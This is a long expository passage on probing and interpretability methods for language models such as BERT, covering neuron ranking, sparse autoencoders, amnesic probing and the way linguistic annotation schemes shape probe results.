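Ranking neurons one at a time can produce a list of neurons that all contain the same information. A better procedure would choose the most informative neuron, then the one that adds the most new information, and so on. With an ordinary neural probe, this requires training a new probe for every candidate at every step, or about 38,400 probes to choose 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

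Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, found a way to train only once. For each value v of a property, such as past or present tense, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the vectors of the words with that value. The probe then applies Bayes' rule:

p(v | h) = p(v) N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_v′ p(v′) N(h; μ_v′, Σ_v′)

Here μ_v is the average vector for value v, Σ_v is the covariance matrix of the dimensions, and N is the Gaussian density. A probe for dimensions 3 and 17 alone uses only entries 3 and 17 of μ_v and the corresponding rows and columns of Σ_v, so testing a new set of dimensions requires no further training.

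They applied this to 36 languages, using the last layer of multilingual BERT and static fastText vectors. On average, about 35 BERT dimensions were enough for a property, and beyond 50, accuracy differed little or not at all from that of the full vector. FastText needed about 10. Sajjad and colleagues give the fastText figure as two, but the original paper claims only that two dimensions can sometimes provide half as much information as 50.

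Torroba Hennigen and colleagues had good reason to prefer mutual information to accuracy as a measure. For Latin, the probe's accuracy was just over 65%, no better than always choosing the most frequent value, and the mutual information was close to zero.

The method depends on the Gaussian assumption, which many dimensions violate. Its estimates of mutual information often started to fall with more dimensions, although adding dimensions can't reduce the true mutual information. The paper reported the highest estimate for any subset so far, which hides the fall. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) found the same problem and confirmed that the Gaussian model gets worse when it has to include dimensions that violate the assumption. The count of 35 therefore depends on both BERT and this probe.

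### Separating the ranking from the probe

In most of these studies, the researchers ranked neurons with a probe, then judged the ranking by that probe's accuracy on the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that a good probe can make up for a bad ranking. They separated the two by combining the linear and the Gaussian probe with seven rankings: the linear one, the Gaussian one, a new one called Probeless, the reverse of each, and a random order. Probeless involves no classifier. It computes the average vector for each value of a property and ranks neurons by how far these averages differ:

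r = Σ_{z,z′} |q(z) − q(z′)|

They tested multilingual BERT on 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In almost half of them, every ranking did better than random order and random order did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In some of the others, the Gaussian probe did better with neurons taken at random, or even from a reversed ranking, than the linear probe did with the neurons it ranked highest. In other cases, the linear probe had this advantage over the Gaussian probe. The Gaussian probe also had lower selectivity, so part of its success came from memorizing words.

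The rankings are still informative, since each probe usually did better with a ranking than with its reverse. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, which suggests that the Gaussian method picks the first few neurons well.

The second objection is that a neuron may encode a property the model does not read from it. Setting neurons to zero was a poor test of this, because about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 could be zeroed without any effect on the output. Antverg and Belinkov therefore shifted the selected neurons from the average for one value towards the average for another:

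h′ = h + α (q(z′) − q(z))

The shift succeeds if the model predicts the same word with a different value, such as "made" instead of "makes". For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 Probeless neurons succeeded in 37% of cases, while zeroing the same neurons never did. The linear ranking reached 29% with 50 neurons and the Gaussian ranking 25% with 80. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons the model uses, although it did worse than the other two in the probing tests.

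This comparison has a flaw similar to the one they criticise. The size of each shift depends on the difference between the averages, and Probeless selects the neurons with the greatest difference, so it tends to change the vector most for a given number of neurons. This may explain some of its advantage. A fairer test would change the vector by the same amount for every ranking. I find it more convincing that the Gaussian ranking often does well in probing and badly in interventions, because the shift does not favour the linear ranking in the same way.

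### Where six rankings agree

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, evaluated neuron-ranking methods by their agreement with one another instead of by probe accuracy. They first showed that a probe's accuracy reveals little about how well the neurons were chosen. With 100 randomly chosen BERT neurons, a linear classifier identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, compared with 95% to 98% for neurons chosen by four different methods. They then measured how much the top neurons from six ranking methods overlapped in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R.

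Only some pairs of methods share over 60% of their top neurons, although the abstract gives that figure for the methods in general. Probeless and the elastic-net probe overlapped by up to 66%, and the elastic-net probe and a probe with only the first penalty overlapped by up to 64%. A probe with only the second penalty shared at most 29% with any other method, and the Gaussian ranking had no substantial overlap with any other method. Randomly chosen neurons overlapped by less than 3%, so even the weaker overlaps are usually greater than chance.

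Agreement between Probeless and the elastic-net probe is the most informative, since Probeless compares averages and the elastic-net probe trains a classifier. Agreement between two probes with almost the same loss is much less surprising, yet it raises both their scores in a vote. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby", and that a method that finds a different but valid set of neurons would score badly.

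### Neurons with several meanings

All these rankings depend on the assumption that the single neuron is a sensible unit. Xin and colleagues (2019) found a few neurons that responded to only one concept and others that responded to several. Bau and colleagues describe a neuron that activates strongly on numbers, but only at the beginning of a sentence, probably because it detects list items. Their tense neuron also responded weakly to nouns such as "videos", presumably because of the final -s. Changing such a neuron can affect more than the intended property.

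One explanation for neurons that respond to several concepts is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept is a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others. Later layers can tell the concepts apart as long as only one is present at a time, but at least one neuron has to respond to all three. According to Fan and colleagues, none of the six methods explicitly identifies neurons in superposition, and only the elastic-net probe could in theory find both neurons with one function and neurons with several.

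If concepts are directions, researchers should look for directions. SVCCA had already pointed this way, since removing just five of its directions cost Bau and colleagues' network 15 BLEU points. The method that later became popular is the sparse autoencoder, which Bricken and colleagues applied to a small Transformer in 2023. It is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reconstruct a model's vectors:

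f = max(0, W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j f_j

The vector f usually has many more entries than h, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. Each entry is a feature, and its column in W_d is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The penalty resembles the first penalty in the elastic-net loss, but it applies to activations instead of a probe's weights, and training needs no labels. Researchers interpret the features much as Kádár and colleagues interpreted neurons, by reading the text that activates them most.

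### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Two studies from 2025 tested whether the new unit, the sparse autoencoder feature, is better in practice. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods for detecting a concept in a model's representations and for steering its output towards one, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. One of the best detection methods took the difference between the average vectors with and without the concept and used it as a single direction. Probeless uses the same difference to rank neurons. For steering, prompting the model worked best.

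Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes trained on features with probes trained on the original vectors. They chose conditions in which a readable set of features ought to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The probes trained on features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes did not consistently improve its performance.

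These results are a good reason to use a plain probe when the concept is known and labelled examples exist. A sparse autoencoder is at a disadvantage here because it learns its features without labels for the concept being tested. It may be better at suggesting concepts that nobody has thought to annotate, the task for which Bau and colleagues had used correlations between models. A benchmark built from known concepts can't measure how well it does that.

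## Whether a model uses what a probe can decode

A model does not necessarily use a property that a probe can decode from its representations, though researchers often conclude that it does. For example, if a probe can predict a sentence's tense from a classifier's representations, the representations contain information about tense, but the classifier may not use it in its decisions.

A very small classifier is enough to see why. Suppose it represents each film review by two numbers, h = (s, t). The first is positive if the review is favourable and negative if it is unfavourable. The second is positive if the review is in the past tense and negative if it is in the present. The output layer computes

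score = 2s + 0t

and labels the review "positive" if the score is above zero. A probe that checks the sign of t gets the tense of every review right. But t has a weight of zero, so changing it never changes the score. Tense is decodable here, and the classifier does not use it.

Researchers can't tell whether a real network uses a property by reading one weight. The property may be spread over many dimensions, and later layers combine these in non-linear ways. Researchers therefore need experiments to find out.

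### How the surveys described the problem

Belinkov and Glass warned in 2018 that a network does not necessarily use the information a classifier finds in it. They wrote that "what may be lacking is a measure of causation", meaning a measure of how the encoding of a property affects the output. They also cited Cífka and Bojar (2018), who found that, across several translation systems, the better a system translated, the worse classifiers did on its representations. One possible reason is that good systems do not learn the sentence meanings that researchers test for. But a low score can also mean that the information is there in a less accessible form, since Artetxe and colleagues (2018) had found information in word embeddings that only became visible after a linear transformation.

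The 2020 primer on BERT recommended more research on what knowledge a model uses and named amnesic probing and pruning as two ways to study this.

Belinkov traced the problem to the design of the experiment. Researchers train the original model, then use it only to produce representations for a separately trained probe. The original task plays no part after the model is trained, so the probe's score can't show whether the property affects the model's predictions. Early probing studies had largely assumed that it did.

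### When the output does not match the probe

An early sign of a gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses came from machine translation. The English simple past does not indicate whether an event is complete or ongoing, but French and Spanish past tenses do, so a translation system has to choose. *Investigating 'Aspect' in NMT and SMT* (Vanmassenhove, Du and Way, 2017) studied this choice. According to Belinkov and Glass, a classifier trained on the encoder's sentence vectors predicted the tense correctly about 90% of the time, but only 79% of the translations had the correct tense. Vanmassenhove and colleagues concluded that some information is lost during decoding.

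The two percentages are weak evidence about whether the system uses the information it encodes. A system that gets the tense right in 79% of its translations may well be using that information most of the time. To find information that the system encoded but failed to use, researchers would have to look at the sentences it got wrong.

*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) compares a network's predictions of missing Basque suffixes with what probes could decode from its internal state. Even when the network predicted the wrong suffix, its state largely contained the information needed for the right one. However, the probes had two hidden layers, so they may have computed some of the answer themselves.

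### Control datasets

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) made a property useless for the task and checked whether a probe could still find it.

The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They took MultiNLI, a large dataset for this task, and kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. This left a control dataset of 69,652 training pairs. Since tense never varies in it, a model cannot use tense to tell the three answers apart. They built two more control datasets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

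They trained several sentence encoders on each control dataset and on random samples of MultiNLI of the same size. One encoder added up the word vectors. The others were BiLSTMs, which read the sentence in both directions and differed in how they combined their hidden states. The table gives the accuracy of the probes in percent, where guessing would score 50%.

| Encoder | Tense, mixed training | Tense, past only | Subject number, mixed training | Subject number, singular only |
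|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 |
| BiLSTM, average state | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| BiLSTM, maximum values | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 |

The encoders that didn't need a property contained almost as much information about it as those that did. Memorizing words can't explain this, because the words that reveal the property differed between the probe's training and test data.

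Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on all of MultiNLI, the tense score of the averaging BiLSTM fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A probe that finds tense in an inference model may be measuring what an earlier model learned from a different task. But with random word vectors and training only on past-tense examples, the score was still 63.1%, compared with 63.8% after mixed training. Some of the remaining information may not come from training, since probes also beat guessing on untrained networks.

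The control datasets were not perfectly uniform. A parser assigned the tense and number labels, and the procedure's labels matched those of an established probing dataset in only 88% to 89% of cases. Some present-tense sentences probably remained in the "past only" data.

A synthetic task avoids this problem. The model receives two strings of the letters a, b and c, and must decide whether they begin with the same letter. The letter c never comes first, so it is irrelevant to the answer. In one version, Ravichander and colleagues inserted a c at a random position in half of the strings. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. When they cut the network from 600 hidden units to 10, it solved the task equally well, but the probe detected the c less often. Networks thus seem to keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

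These experiments show that a model can encode a property its task does not require, but they do not quite show that the model does not use it. A model trained only on past-tense sentences might still react to a present-tense verb, because its training never corrected that reaction. To find out, researchers would have to change the tense and observe the output.

### Correcting the hidden state

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) made such a change in the LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on subject-verb agreement. They first trained probes to predict from the model's internal states whether the main verb should be singular or plural. Probes on the upper layer's hidden state were 90% accurate for sentences in which the model gave the correct verb form the higher probability, and 62% accurate for the rest. In the sentences the model got wrong, the number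 information was often already faulty at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared.

They therefore intervened at that point. After the model had read the subject, they stopped it, applied the probe and computed the probe's error L with respect to the correct number. They then moved the hidden state h a small step in the direction that reduces this error:

h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h, with η = 0.5

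They changed the memory cells in the same way and let the model read the rest of the sentence. It now chose the correct verb form in 85.4% of the ordinary sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of the nonsense sentences, up from 70.7%.

The gain does not make the LSTM a better model in practice, because the researchers had to supply the correct number, but it is good evidence that the LSTM uses the information the probe decoded. If later steps did not use that part of the state to determine number, there would be no reason to expect a small change there to favour the correct verb. The effect also lasted and spread to the network's gates, which the researchers had not changed directly.

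Belinkov and Glass objected that the study did not report the effect on the model's overall quality, for example by measuring perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The study does report no strong differences in such a comparison on a small set of sentences, but it gives figures for only one example. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model originally gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the intervention, "suggests" was clearly more probable, while the values for the other words hardly changed. One example can't rule out side effects, but it suggests that the change was specific to grammatical number.

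### Amnesic probing

To test whether a model uses a property, *Amnesic Probing* removes the property instead of correcting it. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse without that information.

The removal method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), and it works in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the representations.
2. Find the directions in the vector space that the probe relies on.
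3. Project all the representations onto the remaining directions, so that this probe can no longer learn anything from them.
4. Train a new probe on the result and repeat, until a probe does no more than one percentage point better than always choosing the most frequent label.

For a probe with a single weight vector w, the projection is

h′ = h − w (w · h) / (w · w)

This subtracts the part of h in the direction of w. In the small sentiment classifier, a probe that uses only t has w = (0, 1), and the projection turns (s, t) into (s, 0). The score stays the same, so the researcher correctly concludes that the classifier does not use tense.

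Any large change to a representation can damage predictions, whatever information it removes. The paper therefore includes a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this does as much damage, there is no evidence that the model uses the property. In a second control, the researchers give the model the correct label of the property after the removal and retrain the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the damage. (The paper calls this control "selectivity", but it is different from the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang defined for probes.)

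The table shows the results for the last layer of BERT-base. All figures except the number of directions are percentages. Before any removal, BERT identified about 94% of the words correctly. Accuracy was this high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After removal, with labels given back |
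|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relations | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Probes easily decode phrase boundaries at this layer, but removing this information does no harm, so BERT apparently doesn't use it there. It may have used it in an earlier layer.

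Removing part-of-speech information does far more damage than removing random directions, which is evidence that the model uses it. The evidence that the model uses dependency relations is much weaker. Removing them leaves only 30 of the 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions is almost as harmful. When the researchers repeated the test with the predicted words masked, as in BERT's training, both kinds of removal lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 4.7%. By the paper's rule, that result is no evidence of use, although the paper counts dependency information among the properties that matter for word prediction.

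The results for separate word classes make the part-of-speech result more convincing. With masked words, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, and accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0% to 4.3%. For nouns it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. This makes sense, because knowing that the masked word is a conjunction leaves few candidates, compared with thousands for a noun. After the removal, BERT often replaced function words with nouns and verbs, as in one sentence where "and" became "rotate".

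INLP removes only the information that a linear probe can find. When the researchers removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers and let the visible words pass through the rest of the network, probes on the later layers scored only about 6 to 13 points lower than before. The later layers had recovered much of the part-of-speech information, so some of it must have survived the removal in another form.

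Belinkov contrasts this study with the intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues, since one concludes that probes find features the model uses and the other that they do not always do so. The two results are compatible because a probe can find a property the model uses in one case and a property it does not use in another. The probe's accuracy does not show whether the model uses the property.

### Ease of extraction as a clue

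Probe accuracy may still roughly indicate what a model uses. *Amnesic Probing* found practically no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for word prediction. But it compared only six properties and removed between 22 and 738 directions, depending on the property, so it could easily have missed a real relationship.

Lovering, Jha, Linzen and Pavlick (2021) measured how easily a probe can extract a property by using code length, as Voita and Titov had proposed, instead of accuracy. As Belinkov reports, they found that the easier a property was to extract, the more consistent the model's predictions were with it. This fits the results on control datasets better than it may seem. The model's later layers also have to extract a property before they can use it, so they may tend to use the properties that are easiest to extract. A probe can be equally accurate on two properties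 even when one is much easier to extract than the other.

A correlation of this kind helps researchers decide which properties to test, but it can't establish that a model uses a particular one. In the small sentiment classifier, tense is very easy to extract. Tamkin and colleagues (2020) also found a mismatch when they randomized the weights of particular layers before fine-tuning BERT. The layers that mattered most for learning a task were not always those on which probes did best.

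### Training a model to forget

INLP leaves the original model as it is and edits its vectors. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, changed the model itself. They trained BERT further with an adversary, a classifier that tries to predict a concept from the representations while the training pushes the representations to make it fail. In its basic form, adversarial removal minimises

loss = L(main task) − L(concept)

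so the model is rewarded for doing well on its task and for making the concept hard to predict. The difference between the predictions with and without this extra training is then an estimate of the concept's effect.

Other concepts may disappear along with the one under study. A researcher who removes references to a person's gender from a text classifier, for example, may also remove information about occupations that are more common among men or women. Feder and colleagues therefore use a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which others, to choose the training tasks. They use a second classifier to preserve the concepts that should remain. Belinkov notes that they could estimate the effects accurately for models fine-tuned on various tasks.

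The drawback is that the extra training may also teach the model other ways to solve its task, which would make the concept seem less important than it was to the original model. *Amnesic Probing* avoided adversarial training for this reason and because earlier work had found that it did not remove all of the information.

Researchers could measure a concept's effect without editing representations by running the model on a text and on a version that differs only in that concept. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) points out that the second text normally does not exist. It instead uses approximate versions and trains a second model to imitate how the first responds to the text and its approximate version. This makes the intervention easier to interpret, but the quality of the explanation is limited by how well the second model imitates the first.

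### How removal can damage other features

Both INLP and adversarial training depend on a classifier to locate the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a classifier can rely on the wrong features even when the right ones alone would be enough for perfect accuracy.

A linear support vector machine, the probe used in amnesic probing, is trained to maximise the margin, which is the distance between its boundary and the nearest training examples. If another feature helps to separate the most difficult examples, using it increases the margin, so the probe will use it even though its accuracy stays the same.

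The small sentiment classifier can illustrate this as well. Suppose a researcher trains a tense probe on six reviews:

| Review | s | t | Score before removal | Score after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, past | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Favourable, past | 1 | 2 | 2 | −0.64 |
| Favourable, present | 1 | −2 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Unfavourable, past | −1 | 2 | −2 | −3.2 |
| Unfavourable, present | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.8 |
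| Unfavourable, present | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0.64 |

A probe that uses only t separates the tenses perfectly with a margin of 0.5, but a probe with the weights (0.6, 0.8) does so with a margin of 1, because the two most difficult reviews happen to be a favourable one in the past tense and an unfavourable one in the present. Training therefore produces the second probe, and INLP removes the direction (0.6, 0.8), which contains some of the sentiment.

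After this round, the classifier mislabels two of the six reviews. A researcher would see accuracy fall from 100% to 67% and conclude that the classifier had been using tense, although its weight for tense was zero. The edited classifier does depend on tense, since the two favourable reviews in the past tense now get different labels only because their values of t differ. A new probe can still get the tense of four reviews right, so INLP continues and removes the only direction left.

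The controls in amnesic probing offer partial protection. Removing random directions helps little, because in a space of 768 dimensions they will rarely contain much of the sentiment. The second control, which gives the classifier the correct tense and retrains the output layer, is more useful. After the final round, the classifier can then label only four of the six reviews correctly, which shows that more than tense has been removed. After the first round, however, the same control would restore accuracy to 100% and wrongly confirm the result. In the BERT experiments, accuracy did recover for parts of speech and named entities with visible words, which is somewhat reassuring. But supplying the labels and retraining raised accuracy by three to four points even when nothing had been removed, so a return to the original accuracy can hide some damage.

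Kumar and colleagues tested INLP on classifiers that they had prevented from learning to use a concept. They trained each one only on examples with a single value of the concept, as in a control dataset. Removing the concept should then make no difference. They used four tasks:

- detecting contradictions in MultiNLI, with the presence of negation words as the concept;
- detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, with the author's gender as the concept;
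- classifying the sentiment of tweets, with the author's race as the concept;
- detecting number words in synthetic sentences, with sentence length as the concept.

They also varied how often the concept and the task label agreed in the data used for the removal, from 50% (no correlation) upwards. Whenever the two were correlated, INLP eventually reduced the MultiNLI classifier to chance accuracy and the two tweet classifiers to less than 60% accuracy. On the synthetic sentences, it made the classifier useless even without a correlation. In each of these cases, amnesic probing would have wrongly implied that the classifier used the concept.

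Stopping the removal earlier can make the classifier more sensitive to sentence length. On the synthetic sentences with 80% agreement, the researchers stopped when accuracy began to fall. Changing a sentence's length then altered the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal.

Adversarial training also failed. It left part of the concept in the representations, and a classifier that had not used the concept began to use it after the training. The researchers tested a plain version without the second classifier that *CausaLM* uses to protect other concepts, so the results may not apply fully to *CausaLM*. But such protection only covers concepts that the researcher has thought of.

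A more thorough removal method would not solve the problem by itself. If sentiment and tense agree in 80% of the reviews, sentiment alone predicts tense with 80% accuracy. A method that removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict tense must therefore remove some information about sentiment too. This is a serious difficulty because properties of language are rarely independent. For example, most words have only one or two possible parts of speech, so it is hard to remove part of speech from a vector without also removing information about which word the vector represents.

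### What would settle the question

A fall in accuracy is weak evidence of use because almost any damage can cause it. A better test is to change the value of the property and check for a specific, predicted change in the output. For subject-verb agreement, researchers could take sentences in which the model gives the correct singular verb a higher probability than the plural, change the state after the subject from singular to plural, and check whether the plural verb becomes more probable than the singular. Giulianelli and colleagues moved the state only towards the correct number, so their intervention may merely have repaired a poor state. That explanation would be much harder to defend if moving the state the other way also produced the predicted error.

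The result would count as evidence only if the change affected only number. Probes for tense or part of speech should score the same as before, and a change of equal size along a direction for another property should not change the verb's number. Instead of constructing a direction, researchers can copy the state from a second sentence that differs only in number, much as the 2026 study of written reasoning copied hidden states between runs. The model produces the copied state itself, so the later layers are less likely to react to it unnaturally.

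Before relying on such a procedure, researchers should test it on models for which they already know the answer. They could use the string task by Ravichander and colleagues, training one network to compare the first letters, with the letter c inserted at random, and another to detect the c. A sound procedure would report that only the second network uses the c. INLP failed the first part of this test in experiments by Kumar and colleagues, where it wrongly indicated that classifiers used a property they did not use.

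If an intervention on grammatical number passes these checks, it shows that the model uses number at that layer for the verbs tested. It is harder to show that a model does not use a property. Researchers would have to remove the property from every word's representation, show that even a powerful non-linear probe cannot recover it there or in any later layer, and find that the output does not change. Even then, the model could have used the property in an earlier layer and stored only the result, as BERT may do with phrase boundaries.

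## Whether human linguistic categories are the right targets

Researchers who use an intervention that turns a subject from singular to plural assume that a model might represent grammatical number. This is a safe assumption, because a model without information about number would often predict the wrong verb form. Looking for dependency trees or semantic roles is riskier. Linguists devised these categories to describe language and still disagree about the details. Every probing dataset therefore follows one linguistic formalism, or scheme for annotating language, and a probe's score shows how well a model's representations fit that scheme.

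### Arguments for and against established categories

Established categories make claims about models testable and comparable. Two groups that use the same annotated text can compare BERT with ELMo, and a third can repeat the experiment. A century of linguistics has also documented the categories well, which helps researchers explain results. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) describes a further argument, from a school of thought which holds that a model needs linguistic concepts to perform well and to generalise. On this view, a good translation system should represent word forms, grammar and meaning.

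The main objection is that a probe can only confirm what somebody has annotated. Belinkov notes that researchers must rely on existing datasets, which are often limited to English and to certain properties. They must also decide beforehand which properties are relevant to the model's task, which can bias their conclusions. A high score doesn't reveal this bias. For example, Dalvi and colleagues found that BERT separates decimal numbers that are percentages from those that are sums of money. The usual part-of-speech tags put both in one class, so a probe could predict that tag perfectly without revealing the division.

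Rogers and colleagues note that most methods for recovering syntax from BERT look for the structures found in annotated resources, and that the choice of formalism matters. The method matters too, and they cite a study by Htut and colleagues in which RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, did worse than BERT with one way of extracting trees and better with another.

In 2018, Belinkov and Glass described two studies of natural language inference in which networks that developed their own trees during training outperformed networks that learned from linguists' trees. The networks' own trees did not resemble those of any known linguistic theory. Belinkov and Glass took this as a reason to doubt that such networks need to learn syntax. It is weaker evidence that the networks had found a better grammar, because other researchers got good results in translation and sentence classification with simple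 binary trees. The shape of the tree may not matter much for these tasks.

### One sentence under two dependency schemes

Universal Dependencies (UD) is a scheme for annotating many languages consistently. It connects content words, such as nouns and verbs, directly to each other. Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a more recent alternative, gives more prominence to function words such as prepositions. The table shows how each scheme annotates "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA". A word's head is the word it depends on, and "receives" is the root in both schemes.

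| Word | Head in UD | Head in SUD | Steps from "receives" in UD | Steps from "receives" in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | receives | receives | 1 | 1 |
| Netanyahu | receives | receives | 1 | 1 |
| in | capital | receives | 2 | 1 |
| the | capital | capital | 2 | 3 |
| capital | receives | in | 1 | 2 |
| of | USA | capital | 3 | 3 |
| USA | capital | of | 2 | 4 |

Four of the seven words have different heads in UD and SUD. The structural probe learns to reproduce the number of steps between words in the parse tree, so its target for "receives" and "USA" is 2 in UD and 4 in SUD, even though BERT's vectors for the sentence are the same.

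Suppose a model's vectors encoded the SUD tree perfectly. Scored against UD, the tree would have five of the seven connections right, or 71%. If direction also counted, only three would be right, or 43%. A researcher with only UD annotations would conclude that the model had only partly learned syntax.

### Thirteen languages

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared the two annotation schemes on multilingual BERT and on ELMo models for 13 languages. They trained the structural probe on both annotations of the same sentences and combined its predictions of distance and depth into a directed tree for each sentence. Connections could run only from a word with a smaller predicted depth to a word with a greater predicted depth. Of the possible trees, they chose the one with the smallest total distance.

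On average, the probe found the right head more often in UD than in SUD. The difference was 3 percentage points at BERT's layer 7, and 4 points when the probe could use a weighted average of all layers. It exceeded 10 points in Italian and Japanese. The results tended to favour SUD in Basque, and favoured neither scheme clearly in Finnish, Korean or Turkish.

Kulmizev and colleagues tested whether the difference between the schemes came from the amount of training data or from SUD being harder to learn. The difference hardly changed when they cut every training set to 3,664 sentences, the size of the smallest. They also trained ordinary parsers, which could adjust BERT's weights. These did about equally well on both schemes, with 89.9% of heads correct in UD and 89.6% in SUD.

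Tree height, the number of steps from the root to the most distant word, explains more. In the example, it is 3 in UD and 4 in SUD. Across the 13 languages it averages 4.2 in UD and 5.9 in SUD, and UD's lead was greatest in the languages where the heights differ most (a correlation of 0.82). Japanese trees are almost twice as high in SUD (8.2 against 4.4). In Turkish, which relies more on word endings than on separate function words, the difference is small (3.4 against 3.0).

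Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that the syntactic information in BERT and ELMo fits UD better than SUD for most languages. However, the probe itself may cause this result. If the structural probe reproduces long paths less accurately than short ones, it will fit UD's shallower trees better, whatever the model has learned. Parsers score almost equally on the two schemes, which makes this explanation more plausible.

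The study also raises the question of what it would mean for a model to know syntax. Some theories mainly account for the distribution of linguistic forms, others focus on how form relates to meaning, and some use a separate representation for each. A model could do well by one standard and badly by another, so the claim that BERT encodes syntax is incomplete until the researcher says which aspect of syntax they mean. Two members of the group, Kulmizev and Nivre, returned to syntax in neural language models in *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021).

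### Three schemes for semantic roles

The choice of formalism can also change where in the network a property seems to be. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) probed multilingual BERT for semantic roles, using the same English and German texts labelled under three schemes.

| Scheme | How it labels participants | Labels in the English data | Labels in the German data |
|---|---|---|---|
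| PropBank | Numbered roles, such as Arg0 for the participant most like an agent | 5 | 10 |
| VerbNet | About 30 roles shared by all verbs, such as Agent or Instrument | 23 | 29 |
| FrameNet | Roles specific to a type of situation, such as Buyer and Seller | 189 | 300 |

The probe received the vectors of a verb and one participant, and learned separate layer weights for each. Kuznetsov and Gurevych compared these weights with those of probes for simpler tasks, such as identifying a word's dictionary form or its dependency relation.

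For the participants, the probe relied on much the same layers as a probe for dependency relations, whichever scheme supplied the labels. For the verbs, it again used the layers that are important for syntax when the labels came from English PropBank, but relied more on the layers that identify the word itself when they came from VerbNet or FrameNet. This makes sense because VerbNet and FrameNet both assign roles according to groups of related verbs, so the probe has to identify the verb's group.

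The German results show that a scheme's name is not enough to tell what a probe will learn from its labels. German PropBank uses the same kind of numbered labels as English PropBank, yet the weights for its verbs resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet. Its labels come from a corpus originally annotated with FrameNet, and the numbering is consistent only within each type of situation. Kuznetsov and Gurevych suggest that this led the probe to learn groups of verbs.

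These results qualify the claim that BERT processes semantic roles after syntax. Tenney and colleagues based that claim on English PropBank, the closest of these schemes to syntax. With FrameNet labels, part of the same task draws on lower layers. However, the study covers only one task and doesn't separate the effect of the theory behind a scheme from the effect of the number of labels. A probe choosing among 189 roles may need more information about the verb than one choosing among 5, regardless of the theory.

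### Nonsense sentences

Even with a single formalism, a probe can find the right tree without using syntax. Anyone who knows what "dog", "bone" and "chew" mean can guess how they are connected in a sentence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, therefore tested probes on sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky". They took English sentences with UD annotations and replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words in the same grammatical form. These replacements left the trees unchanged, so a probe that used only syntax should do equally well on the new sentences.

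They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They scored the first, the structural probe, by the correlation between predicted and true distances. On ordinary sentences, BERT was 0.078 ahead of a baseline that ignores the words and returns the most common tree for the sentence's length. On nonsense, that lead shrank to 0.037, and GPT-2 fell slightly below a baseline that connects each word to the next (0.580 against 0.584).

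The second probe was a simple parser, and its percentage of correct connections fell by 15.4 points on average. All three models stayed ahead of the baselines with this probe. BERT still led static word vectors with position information by 20.4 points, which would be hard to explain if the probe had relied on meaning alone.

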